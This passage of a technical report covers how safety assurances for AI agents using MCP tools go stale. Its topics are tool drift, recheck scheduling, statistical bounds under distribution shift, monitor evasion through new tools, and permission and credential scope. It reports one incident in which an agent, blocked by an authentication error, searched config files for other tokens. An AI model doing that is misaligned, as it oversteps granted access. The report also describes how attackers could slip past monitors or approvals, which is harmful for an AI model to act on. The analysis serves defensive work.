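The only measurement of live behaviour among these studies is small. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent identical test calls to 59 tools on 16 public servers, then repeated them ten times or so over eleven weeks. The servers' recorded versions stayed the same throughout, yet seven tools gave answers that differed by more than their normal variation:

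- Three belonged to a weather service, where new readings are to be expected.
- One recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers moved steadily away from the originals and had nothing in common with them after 55 days.
- Three changed when the researchers reinstalled the same versions. The installer had probably fetched a different release of a supporting library, and only the wording of error messages changed.

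Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice. They chose the servers by hand and included only read-only tools that need no login, so seven in 59 is not an estimate for tools in general. The finding does show that recording a version number is not enough to ensure that a tool's output stays the same.

### An agent with 20 servers

Most agents use more than one server, and the chance that something changes rises quickly with the number. Suppose that someone picks 20 servers independently and at random from the registry. Each has an 88.1% chance of keeping the same record for 30 days, so the chance that at least one record changes is:

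1 − 0.881²⁰ ≈ 92%

For descriptions, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.967²⁰, or about 49%. With five servers the chances are 47% and 16%.

This formula resembles the one that failed above, but it multiplies across servers instead of days. This is valid if the servers are chosen independently, even if some change far more often than others. In practice the choices may not be independent, because a company might take several servers from one publisher that updates them all together. If all 20 always changed at the same time, the chance of any change would be only 11.9%.

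The servers in a working agent also differ from a random sample of the registry. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 npm servers from the registry at random and tried once to start each, without repairs or login details. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with the test program, and 37.5% failed for reasons other than missing credentials. The registry average therefore includes many servers that nobody could use, and abandoned servers presumably seldom change. If so, 92% is too low for an agent built from maintained servers.

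However, many of those changes will be harmless, and none of these studies measured what share would make a claim in a safety case false. The 92% is best read as the chance that there will be at least one change to review within a month.

The amount of rechecking work is a separate calculation that starts from the daily rate of 1.47%. At that rate, 20 servers produce about nine record changes a month, from only two or three servers on average. A company with 20 servers could review every change, but someone auditing the whole registry has to be more selective.

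### Ways to schedule rechecks

Bharti compared three policies for keeping an auditor's verdicts on server descriptions matched to the currently published text. The auditor reads and judges every description.

The auditor can recheck the servers that have changed most often. Bharti ranked servers by how often they changed in the first 44 or 60 days, then checked which ones changed afterwards. Rechecking the top 5% caught 26–29% of the already listed servers whose records later changed, five to six times as many as rechecking a random 5% would. For changes to descriptions, which are what this auditor reads, the figure was only 19–22%.

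Description rewrites are somewhat predictable from a server's history. In one comparison, servers that had already rewritten their description were 4.8 times as likely to rewrite it later as servers that had not. But few servers have such a history. After 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 had changed their description, about enough to fill a list of the top 5% (609 servers). A much longer list would have to include servers with no recorded changes, and their identical histories give no basis for choosing among them.

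New servers are an even larger gap because they have no history to rank. They make up about half of the servers whose descriptions change, so the top-5% list catches only 9–12% of all such servers. An auditor could make the list look better by reporting that the same 5% of servers produce 47% of all later record changes, but many of those are repeat changes to a few busy servers.

Under **content binding**, the auditor stores each verdict with a hash of the exact text reviewed. When the published text no longer matches the hash, the verdict is void and the auditor reads the new text. Comparing hashes for the whole registry takes very little computation, so most of the work is reading the texts that no longer match. There were about 39 of these a day in the last 30 days of Bharti's panel.

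Bharti first estimated this at about 20 a day, from the share of descriptions that change within 30 days. That share leaves out servers that arrive during the month, and it counts a server only once however often it changes. The share is the right number for estimating whether an old audit is still current, but it is too low for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

In a **periodic sweep**, the auditor rereads everything on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has changed. With about 19,000 servers, a weekly sweep takes about 2,700 reviews a day and a monthly one about 630. The workload grows with the registry, which according to Afsar had reached 24,135 servers by 22 August, enough to require nearly 3,450 reviews a day for a weekly sweep.

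| Policy | Workload for about 19,000 servers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the top 5% by past change | About 950 servers each round | Misses about four in five listed servers that change their description, and all new ones |
| Content binding | About 39 reviews a day | Misses changes that leave the reviewed text the same |
| Weekly sweep | About 2,700 reviews a day | A verdict can be out of date for 7 days |
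| Monthly sweep | About 630 reviews a day | A verdict can be out of date for 30 days |

Bharti recommends content binding backed by periodic sweeps. Content binding takes about a seventieth of the work of a weekly sweep and responds sooner. But it can only void an existing verdict, so the auditor still needs the sweep to pick up new servers and anything else that was missed. The hashing also has to be consistent. When Bharti first looked for outdated verdicts, 34 of the 781 mismatches were false alarms, because the original program had removed stray spaces before computing the hash and the checking program had not.

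Any edit changes a hash, whether or not the edit matters. A corrected spelling mistake voids a verdict just as a new instruction to the model would, so someone has to read both. Reviewing 39 mismatches a day is manageable, but an auditor who bound verdicts to full tool definitions would probably face more, since those definitions are longer and include every parameter.

### Verdicts that were out of date from the start

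All three policies assume that the auditor reads the current text. Bharti, who runs the commercial registry scanner mcpindex.ai, found that 747 of its 18,543 live verdicts (4.0%) applied to descriptions that were no longer published. In 368 cases, the publisher had changed the text after the scanner judged it. In the other 379, the text had already been replaced by the time the scanner judged it, because the scanner was working from an old copy of the registry.

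Expiry dates would not have solved this, because only 13 of the 747 verdicts had expired, and a new verdict appears current even when it is based on an old copy of the registry. More frequent sweeps would not have helped either if they had read the same copy. Bharti's scanner now issues verdicts only from copies of the registry no more than 24 hours old, and it marks a verdict as stale when the hash no longer matches.

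These counts come from one company's unpublished data, so nobody else can check them, and other scanners may do better or worse. Bharti also has a commercial interest in continuous rechecking, although the comparison of policies uses the public registry panel. The same problem could affect any monitor or permission system that relies on a saved copy of a tool's definition instead of checking the server.

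### Rechecking what a tool does

Content binding protects only the text that someone reviewed. Chen and colleagues propose rechecking a tool's behaviour by recording its answers to a set of test calls when it is first approved, then repeating the calls later and comparing the answers. They tried this on servers where they had deliberately altered ten tools. With up to 512 test calls per tool, the method detected eight of the ten and raised no false alarms on 67 unaltered tools. It missed the other two no matter how many calls the researchers made, because none of the stored calls touched the part that had changed.

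Test calls also actually run the tool, so Chen and colleagues restrict them to read-only tools and isolated copies. The purchasing company could not safely test `draft_payment` on its real bank account, but it could repeat its original tests on the dummy account every night. If the vendor changed the default so that drafts went straight to the bank, the company would find out by the next morning. The tests would not detect the `submit` parameter, which was added after the company wrote them. Comparing hashes of the tool's definition would reveal the change, if the company fetched the definition from the vendor's server each time.

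## What statistical guarantees survive a change in the data

When a recheck finds that a tool has changed, the company has to decide how far it can still rely on its earlier test results. The change is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to test a system and the data it receives in use. Several proven guarantees still hold under such a shift. Each depends on a condition, such as a limit on the size of the shift or prompt reporting of every error, and these conditions are often hard to meet for AI agents.

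### What a clean test result establishes

Suppose the purchasing company runs its agent on 300 test invoices, and none of them leads to an unapproved payment. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is just under 1%:

(1 − 0.00994)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The company can therefore have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With n trials and no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind back to 1934 and notes that demonstrating a very small failure rate takes very many trials. A limit of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

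A clean result also does little to distinguish a fairly safe system from a very safe one. An agent that fails once in 10,000 cases will pass 300 trials 97% of the time, and one that fails once in a million will almost always pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if harm is rarer than a level that depends on the number of trials, observing no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as harm raises the harm rate, which can move a system above that level.

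These calculations assume that the trials are independent, so 300 nearly identical invoices provide much less evidence than 300 different ones. The 1% limit also applies only to invoices like those in the test, handled with the tools as they were during the test.

### How far a failure rate can move

The simplest guarantee for a shift uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

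d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the test invoices were 70% routine and 30% urgent, the invoices in use are 60% routine and 40% urgent, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.1.

A failure is also an event, so its probability cannot change by more than the distance:

failure rate after the shift ≤ failure rate before + d

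If the failure rate was 1% and the distance between the old and new data is 0.1, the new failure rate could be as high as 11%. That would happen if the shift replaced a tenth of the cases, all of them successes, with failures. The true rate may well be much lower, and could even be below 1%.

The bound adds the distance to the old rate, so it is of little use for very rare failures. For a claim of one failure in ten million cases, a distance of 0.001 raises the permitted rate 10,000-fold. The distance is also hard to measure, because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples without already knowing something about the distributions (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010, *A theory of learning from different domains*).

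The bound also depends on what counts as a case. If a case is only the incoming email, the bound assumes that the same email still leads to the same result. That assumption fails if the vendor changes the default of `draft_payment` so that every draft goes straight to the bank. The emails haven't changed, so the distance is zero, but the agent now makes payments that nobody approved. Ben-David and colleagues' version of the bound therefore includes an extra term for changes in the correct answers. They expect this term to be small in practice, which is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter that moves to a new user, but much less so for a rewritten tool.

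### A bound that uses measurable quantities

Ben-David and colleagues also proved a bound that replaces total variation distance with something people can estimate. It applies to a classifier, such as a monitor that sorts actions into safe and harmful, chosen from a fixed family of classifiers:

new error ≤ old error + ½D + sampling margin + λ

D measures the difference between the old and new data as twice the largest change in how often any two classifiers in this family disagree. Researchers estimate a simpler version of D by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, this simpler measure is small. Researchers do not need to know which new cases are harmful to make this estimate.

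The sampling margin accounts for estimating D from a limited sample, and it can be very large. For a simple family with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, the margin at 95% confidence is 57 percentage points with 10,000 cases each from before and after the change, and still about 7 points with a million each. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which factors matter than for certifying a particular monitor.

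The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on old and new data that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It can be large even when D is zero. Suppose 30% of the calls that a monitor checks are ordinary uses of `draft_payment`, which were safe before the vendor changed the default and are harmful afterwards. These calls look identical before and after the change, so any classifier that reads only the calls must be wrong about each of them in one period or the other. This makes λ at least 30 points. The company can't learn this from the calls alone, because estimating λ requires someone to find out which of the new calls did harm.

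### Reweighting old test results

If only the mix of cases has changed, it is often possible to correct the old results without running new tests. In importance weighting, each old case counts in proportion to how much more common it has become:

weight = probability in the new data / probability in the old data

Suppose a company tested a monitor on harmful actions, 90% of which used an email tool and 10% a file-sharing tool. The monitor caught 96% of the email actions and 86% of the file-sharing actions, or 95% overall. If harmful actions are now split evenly between the two tools, each email action in the test gets a weight of 0.56 and each file-sharing action a weight of 5, which gives a corrected catch rate of 91%.

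The correction becomes unreliable when the old data include few examples of something that is now common. If only one of 1,000 old tests had used file sharing, that test would have a weight of 500 and would determine half of the estimate. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a single data point can dominate in this way. The weights are also uncertain. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the density ratio is bounded or known exactly.

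Importance weighting fails for a new tool because the tool never appeared in the tests, so there is no old case to give extra weight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that importance weighting is exact when the old data cover every kind of new case and otherwise underestimates the risk.

### A monitor and a new tool

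Suppose that this monitor catches 95% of harmful actions through the old tools, but only 50% of those through a new one. If a fifth of harmful actions use the new tool, the monitor catches:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

The miss rate rises from 5% to 14%, although the monitor performs as well as before on everything it was tested on. The table compares the true miss rate with the rate the company would calculate from its old tests, assuming the old tools are used in the same proportions as before.

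| Harmful actions that use the new tool | True miss rate | Upper limit from total variation distance | Estimate from importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 14% | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 55% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The weighted estimate improves as the monitor gets worse, because it counts only misses through old tools. Rescaling the weights to add up to one would keep the estimate at 5%, which is still wrong. The upper limit from total variation distance holds in every row, but it is too high because it counts everything that goes through the new tool as a miss.

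To do better, the company has to test the monitor on the new tool. Fang and colleagues propose a method for training classifiers that reweights old data where it covers the new cases and uses fresh, labelled examples for the rest. The same idea works here. If the monitor catches 50 of 100 harmful test actions through the new tool, its catch rate for that tool is 50%, give or take about 10 points. Since the new tool accounts for only a fifth of harmful actions, this adds only about 2 points of uncertainty to the overall miss rate of 14%.

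All of this assumes that the share of actions using the new tool is fixed. An attacker who knows about the gap can use the new tool for every action, and the monitor will miss half of them. An agent may also favour a new tool without meaning to evade anything, as the purchasing agent did when it used `submit` because it was the quickest option. If the agent or an attacker chooses which tool to use, the relevant miss rate may be 50% instead of 14%. That 50% is an average over the harmful actions in the test, so an attacker could push the rate higher by finding the kinds that the monitor handles worst.

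### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes any predictive model and puts a range around its predictions that contains the true answer at a chosen rate. Suppose the company has a program that predicts the amount of each invoice, so that the finance team can query unusual ones. To get a range that is right 90% of the time, the company would:

1. Collect 99 past invoices that it did not use to build the program.
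2. Calculate how far each prediction was from the true amount.
3. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest, say €400.
4. Use a range of €400 on either side of each new prediction.

The new invoice brings the number of errors to 100. If its error is equally likely to have any rank among them, it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This works even if the program is poor, although a poor program will produce wide ranges.

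The argument requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the invoices is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, but invoices whose amounts drift upwards are not. The 90% is also an average over all invoices, so the range could be right for nearly every invoice from large suppliers and wrong for most of those from small ones.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measured how drift affects prediction ranges, using two and a half years of Australian electricity data. Ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 85.2% of the time, and did much worse for a long stretch in the middle. When the researchers shuffled the same data into random order, which makes them exchangeable, the figure was 89.9%. In another experiment, they used US counties in the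 Eastern time zone to predict changes in the vote elsewhere, and the ranges contained the true value only 74.3% of the time.

They also proved a limit on how much coverage a shift can remove. Let Z be the whole sequence of cases, including the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new case and the i-th old case swap places. If each old case has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, then:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

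If swapping an old case with the new one doesn't change the data's distribution, no coverage is lost. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that old cases reduce coverage when they differ from the new one and still have a high weight. Giving recent cases more weight therefore helps. On the electricity data, reducing the weight by 1% for each step back in time restored coverage to 89.0%.

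Giving recent cases more weight takes time to work after a sudden change. If the cases are independent and the weight shrinks by a factor ρ with each step into the past, the loss of coverage k cases after the change is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, the loss is at most 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. The purchasing agent handles 20 invoices a day, so 300 cases would take 15 days. The company could reduce the weight of old cases faster, but with ρ = 0.9 so little data would count that a 90% range would have to include every possible amount.

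The bound is also useless if the new data are completely unlike the old. Barber and colleagues state that no method can guarantee coverage in this case without further assumptions.

### Adjusting after each error

Instead of limiting the size of the shift, a company can keep correcting the range as results come in. In Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the method has a target error rate α, say 10%, and a working rate αₜ that it uses to set the range for case t. After each case, it updates the working rate:

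αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the true answer was outside the range and 0 if it was inside, and γ is the step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. Each error lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel out one error, so the working rate has no net change when the error rate is 10%.

Over T cases, the average error rate satisfies:

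|average error rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

This guarantee holds for any data, including data chosen by an adversary. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, among other data. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary conformal ranges failed to cover the stock volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the coverage of the adaptive ranges stayed close to the 90% target.

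But the guarantee applies only over the long run. With a target and starting rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 cases the average could still be off by 18 percentage points, and it takes 18,100 cases to guarantee an average within one point of the target. That is about two and a half years at 20 invoices a day, or nine days at 2,000 a day. A larger step size reduces the number of cases needed but makes the ranges fluctuate more. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods that don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance.

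The method also has to make errors to adapt. Starting from a working rate of 10%, it could be wrong 23 times in a row before the range became wide enough to include everything. This may be acceptable for invoice predictions, but not for an action such as publishing a password, because later successes do not undo the damage.

The guarantee holds in the worst case because a range that includes every possible answer is never wrong. With such a range, the finance team's check would meet its target error rate but never flag an invoice as unusual.

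A company could instead apply the update rule to a monitor's alarm threshold and count an error whenever a harmful action gets through. At the most cautious threshold, the monitor would send every action to a person. But the company would need to learn soon after each action whether that action had done harm. It might discover an unapproved payment only when it reconciles its accounts at month's end, and it might never discover a data leak. Gibbs and Candès designed their method for cases where the true answer arrives at every step, and they list delayed and batched answers as an open problem.

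### Detecting a shift by betting

Another approach is to watch for a shift in the data and raise an alarm, which does not require anyone to label each case as a success or failure. But a program that keeps looking for differences will eventually find some by chance, so a useful detector must limit false alarms.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, achieve this by treating detection as a betting game. Before each new case arrives, a program uses the earlier cases to guess what has changed and writes a scoring function that should give higher scores after the change. The return r on the bet is the new case's score minus the average score of a calibration set, which is a sample collected before monitoring began. The program adds one unit of money at every step and reinvests its winnings:

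new wealth = (1 + old wealth) × (1 + λr)

In this formula, λ is the size of the bet, which the researchers set to 0.5. If nothing has changed, the bets break even on average, and the expected wealth grows only by the one unit added with each case. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 cases. If something has changed and the program's guess is good, wealth grows exponentially. A steady return of 0.3 would take wealth from zero to the threshold in 35 cases.

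The program keeps this protection however often it changes its guess, as long as it chooses each scoring function before the new case arrives and without using the calibration set. The proof also assumes independent cases, and the guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows. In simulations, a calibration set of 30 cases was enough.

The researchers tried this on three kinds of data:

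- In restaurant reviews, they raised the share that mention ambiance from 52% to 88%.
- In bird photographs, they made yellow bills or white crowns more common.
- In clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, they looked for the effect of a real software update.

The adaptive detectors were generally faster than detectors with a fixed measure of change, at the same rate of false alarms. A fixed measure can be slow even if someone has guessed the right change, because it is hard to express the guess in a form the detector can use. On the restaurant reviews, a detector built around a description of ambiance was slower than one in which a language model inferred the topic.

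The scribe's vendor had disclosed the date of its update but not what had changed. The detector found a real shift, but it was apparently an improvement. The drafts had become more concise, so clinicians had to cut unnecessary material less often. Many rheumatologists also reported that the notes were better organised and more precise about medication.

Applying the method to agents raises two problems. First, an agent's actions within a task depend on one another, which breaks the independence assumption, although a company could treat each whole task as one case. Second, the version that uses a language model to describe the changes is vulnerable to changes in that model, just as the agent it monitors is vulnerable to changes in its own. Zhou and colleagues warn that providers may switch model versions without notice, which would invalidate the limit on false alarms.

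### Out-of-distribution detection for agents

Shift detection looks for a change in a stream of cases, while out-of-distribution detection checks whether a single case is unlike a system's training data. One technique for images hides part of a picture and has a model fill in the gap. If the reconstruction differs greatly from the original, the picture is probably unlike the training images.

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes a two-layer design for monitoring agents. The first layer flags unfamiliar inputs. The second shows a human operator what the agent is doing internally, so that the operator can decide whether to intervene. The design includes the second layer because an alert about an unfamiliar input does not show whether the agent is about to fail or is adapting successfully.

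The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not test it. The paper also assumes that the underlying infrastructure is reliable, which excludes API failures and software dependency problems, and that other security measures handle hostile inputs. These exclusions cover many of the changes that matter most for an agent that uses other people's tools.

Even without these exclusions, it is hard to decide how sensitive the detector should be. Flehmig and colleagues distinguish inputs that merely look different from inputs for which the correct response has changed. An invoice in a new layout merely looks different, and a competent agent should handle it. If the detector flags every such invoice, the operator will receive many false alarms and may start to ignore them.

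### Harmless alarms and undetected failures

Whether a shift is detectable has little to do with whether it is harmful. If the vendor of `draft_payment` changed its date format, every call would look new, so the total variation distance between old and new calls would be 1. Any good detector would raise an alarm, although no payment was at risk. Barber and colleagues show mathematically that coverage depends on how much the distribution of prediction errors changes, and that distribution can stay almost constant while the raw data change a great deal.

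The changed default, by contrast, leaves the emails and the agent's calls exactly as before, so no detector that reads only those could find a difference, however much data it had. An attacker can also hide by making each harmful request look like an ordinary one.

Rare failures are also hard to detect because they produce so few examples. Suppose an update causes one invoice in 1,000 to go to the wrong account. At 20 invoices a day, the first misdirected payment would occur after about 50 days on average, and one odd case among 1,000 would barely affect a detector's score. That payment alone could exceed the company's €1,000 annual limit on losses.

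Detectors do better when they have data on outcomes as well as on inputs and calls. The company could catch the changed default without statistics by comparing the bank statement with the list of approved drafts every evening. It would then find the first unapproved payment the same day.

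## How permissions go out of date

Comparing the bank statement with the approved drafts would reveal an unapproved payment, but only after the money had gone. A permission system checks each call before the tool runs, so it can stop the payment. But it relies on approvals that people gave for tools that may have changed since.

### From discovery to the call

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, describe how an agent comes to use an MCP tool. In simplified form:

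1. The client asks each server for its tools and receives their definitions.
2. The model reads the definitions and chooses a tool and its inputs.
3. The permission system looks for a rule or an earlier approval that covers the call. If it finds none, it may ask the user.
4. The client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server.
5. The server runs its code and returns a result to the model.

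The approval in step 3 may be months old, but the server runs whatever code its owner currently has installed. Bhatt and colleagues point out that clients typically do not fetch the definition again and compare it with the approved one before each call. Even a fresh approval has a weak basis, because the tool's publisher wrote the description the user is judging, and the protocol does not verify it.

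### What an approval can be attached to

When the manufacturing company approves `draft_payment`, its software has to link the approval to something, and the simplest choice is the tool's name. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification page, makes the name a tool's unique identifier and includes no version number or hash in the definition. The table compares the name with alternatives for three changes the vendor might make.

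| Approval attached to | Vendor adds `submit` | Vendor makes sending the default | Vendor corrects a spelling mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's name | Missed | Missed | No new prompt |
| An exact version | Caught if the vendor changes the version number | Caught if the vendor changes the version number | New prompt if the vendor changes the version number |
| A hash of the definition | Caught | Missed, unless the definition changes too | New prompt |
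| A list of parameters | Caught when the agent uses `submit` | Missed | No new prompt |
| An effect ("moves no money") | Caught if something checks the effect | Caught if something checks the effect | No new prompt |

The code editor Cursor used to tie a user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name and not to its contents, as Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* explains. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) records that, after a user had approved a harmless server, an attacker with access to the configuration file could replace it with a malicious command, and Cursor would not ask again. Cursor fixed this in July 2025 by asking for approval again after any modification, and Cyber Security News reported that even adding a single space triggers the request.

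Version numbers depend on how the vendor assigns them. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026) describes proposed guidance under which only a breaking change to a tool's schema requires a new major version. Adding an optional parameter such as `submit` breaks nothing, so it could arrive in a minor version. A company that had approved "version 2" would receive it automatically, while one that had approved exactly 2.1.0 would not. Vaughan also mentions a rule that servers must not change behaviour under an existing name and version, but a client cannot verify that a remote server follows it.

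An approval that lists the permitted parameters (supplier, amount and invoice number) blocks any call that includes another parameter, such as `submit`, even if nobody at the company knows that parameter exists. It doesn't detect a changed default, and neither does the Airlock's check of a call's inputs.

An approval for an effect, such as "may prepare payments but not send them", comes closest to what the company wants, but it is hard to tell what effect a call will have. MCP servers can add annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, but the specification requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and even an honest vendor can forget to update them.

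A classifier can estimate the effect instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier in that mode evaluates an action's real-world impact, not just the text of the command. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it could detect `submit: true` in a call but not a changed default.

A check is most reliable where the action takes effect. If the bank credential gave access only to a separate account, and a clerk transferred money into it for each approved invoice, an unapproved payment could never exceed that account's balance, whatever the tool did.

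### When a definition changes after approval

MCP gives clients two ways to keep up with changed definitions. They can subscribe to change notices, which a server may send only if the client has explicitly requested them (Model Context Protocol (2026)). A notice indicates only that the list has changed, so the client must fetch the list again and work out what is different. Since July 2026, tool lists must also include a suggested cache lifetime, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

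Neither feature requires a client to ask for approval again. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists all the changes in the July revision, and none of them adds a hash for tools or a rule on renewed approval. A proposal to require servers to publish a hash for every tool was still open in May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that builds MCP security software.

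Clients differ in how they handle changes to a server's tools. According to its documentation, Claude Code refreshes the tools when a server sends a notice, without the user having to reconnect. A new parameter can then reach the model quickly, while a permission rule based on the tool's name still applies.

ChatGPT has stricter controls on the servers that companies connect to it. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that, after an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and inputs. Later changes take effect only when an administrator reviews and publishes them, and the review screen shows how each existing action has changed. Under this arrangement, the purchasing agent would not have seen `submit` in June, and its ordinary calls would probably have kept working.

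The snapshot would not have protected the company against a changed default, because the server applies the default itself. OpenAI also does not notify administrators when a server needs review. They might find out only when calls start to fail, and a new optional parameter does not necessarily make calls fail.

Bhatt and colleagues' proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), would make renewed approval part of the protocol. Publishers sign each definition cryptographically and must issue a new signed version for any change. A client that receives a definition then does the following:

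- It rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
- It asks the user for approval if the version is newer than the approved one.
- It reports possible tampering and asks again if the version is the same but the hash is different.
- It logs a warning if the version is older, and follows a policy on whether to allow it.

The signature alone would not have helped the purchasing company, because it proves who published a definition, and the vendor did publish the one with `submit`. The renewed approval would have helped if the person who received the request had noticed the parameter and understood what it did.

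ETDI can also include a hash of the API contract, the formal description of the requests that the tool's underlying service accepts. If the contract states the default, changing the default changes the hash. But the vendor can rewrite the code behind a remote endpoint without changing the contract, and no hash of a definition can reveal this, because the client never receives the code. Assay's *PLAN P56B TOOL DEFINITION DIGEST BINDING 2026q2* (2026), a design plan for a similar feature, states that recording a definition's hash does not make the tool safe or trusted.

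Errico and colleagues report a real case in which an unofficial server for the email service Postmark silently copied every outgoing message to attackers. A definition can truthfully describe a tool as sending email and still leave out behaviour like this.

If the company runs the server on its own machines, it can install one exact release and hash the program as well. This gives much less protection if the program only forwards requests to the vendor's website. ETDI is also untested in practice. Bhatt and colleagues built a demonstration but report no measurements of it, and they acknowledge that ETDI needs wide adoption by publishers and clients.

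### Tools that the agent gains automatically

Suppose the vendor doesn't change `draft_payment` but adds `pay_batch`, a tool that sends several payments at once. Whether the agent can use it depends on how the company wrote its rules. In Claude Code, a rule that names only a server matches all of that server's tools, including any the vendor adds later, so a rule that allows the server also allows `pay_batch`. A list of forbidden tools also fails to block it, because nobody knew to put it on the list. An allowlist, which permits only the tools it names, blocks `pay_batch` until someone adds it.

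Apps that AI agents use routinely gain new actions. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* announced new actions for four existing ChatGPT apps, including some that write data where the app supports it. Some of them needed wider access, which OpenAI asked administrators to review. A company that had approved one of these apps for looking up documents might now have an app that can also edit them.

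The default settings vary even within one company's products. OpenAI generally disables new apps for Enterprise and Edu customers until an administrator enables them, but enables many apps by default in ChatGPT Business. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and servers, gives an unknown agent no tool access until someone grants it and requires any component that encounters an error to deny the call.

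An allowlist is only as strict as its broadest entry, and people tend to write broad entries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that allows some shell commands. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% had rules that are almost as broad, such as allowing any Python or JavaScript program, which can then run other commands. The share of users with these shell rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

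Anthropic's auto mode ignores the broadest permission rules because they would let commands bypass its classifier. These rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Credentials with too much reach

A permission rule controls which calls the agent can make, but once the server receives a call, it can do anything the credential allows. For example, the purchasing company's bank credential already allowed the server to submit payments before the vendor's update.

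Credentials for online services usually contain scopes, which are labels for what the holder may do, such as reading files or sending payments. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several ways in which scopes become too wide:

- If a server does not specify which scopes it needs, the client requests every scope that the server supports. The reasoning is that a general-purpose client cannot judge which ones matter, so the user and the authorisation service should decide.
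- When a task needs a new scope, the client asks for it together with all the scopes it requested before. This avoids losing permissions that the agent still needs, but it also means that the total tends to grow.
- A service may change what a scope permits without changing its label. If "write payments" used to mean creating drafts and now includes sending them, every existing credential has gained that power.

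The recommended remedy is to start with a minimal set of scopes and request more only when an operation first needs them. In the purchasing example, the first call with `submit` would then have triggered a request for permission to send payments. This approach works only if the service offers separate scopes, and many do not. *SEP*, a discussion of a proposed change to MCP, gives an example from GitHub's server (SamMorrowDrums, 2025). Someone who wants the agent to read only public code may still have to grant access to all their private code, because the server can't determine in advance whether a call will request public or private code.

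An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic's log of internal incidents describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. A review of the agent's official credentials would not have included those tokens.

Expiry dates limit how long an unnecessary grant can last. If the company's approval of the payment server had lapsed every 30 days, there would have been a 14/30 chance, or about 47%, of it lapsing in the two weeks between the June update and the urgent email. Someone would then have had to read the new definition before renewing. Many access tokens expire, but software commonly uses a second token to renew them in the background, without anyone reviewing the grant. OpenAI advises administrators to set up this kind of renewal so that users do not have to log in again.

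### Tools that are safe separately but not together

The purchasing company might review every tool carefully and still miss a danger that comes from combining them. If an agent has 20 tools, adding another creates 20 new pairs and 190 new sets of three. A review of the new tool alone would consider none of these combinations.

Errico and colleagues use a known warning sign called the "lethal trifecta", a set of three conditions that together put an agent at risk. The agent can read private data, it reads text that outsiders wrote, and it can communicate with the outside world. Outsiders can then plant instructions in that text to try to make the agent send them the data.

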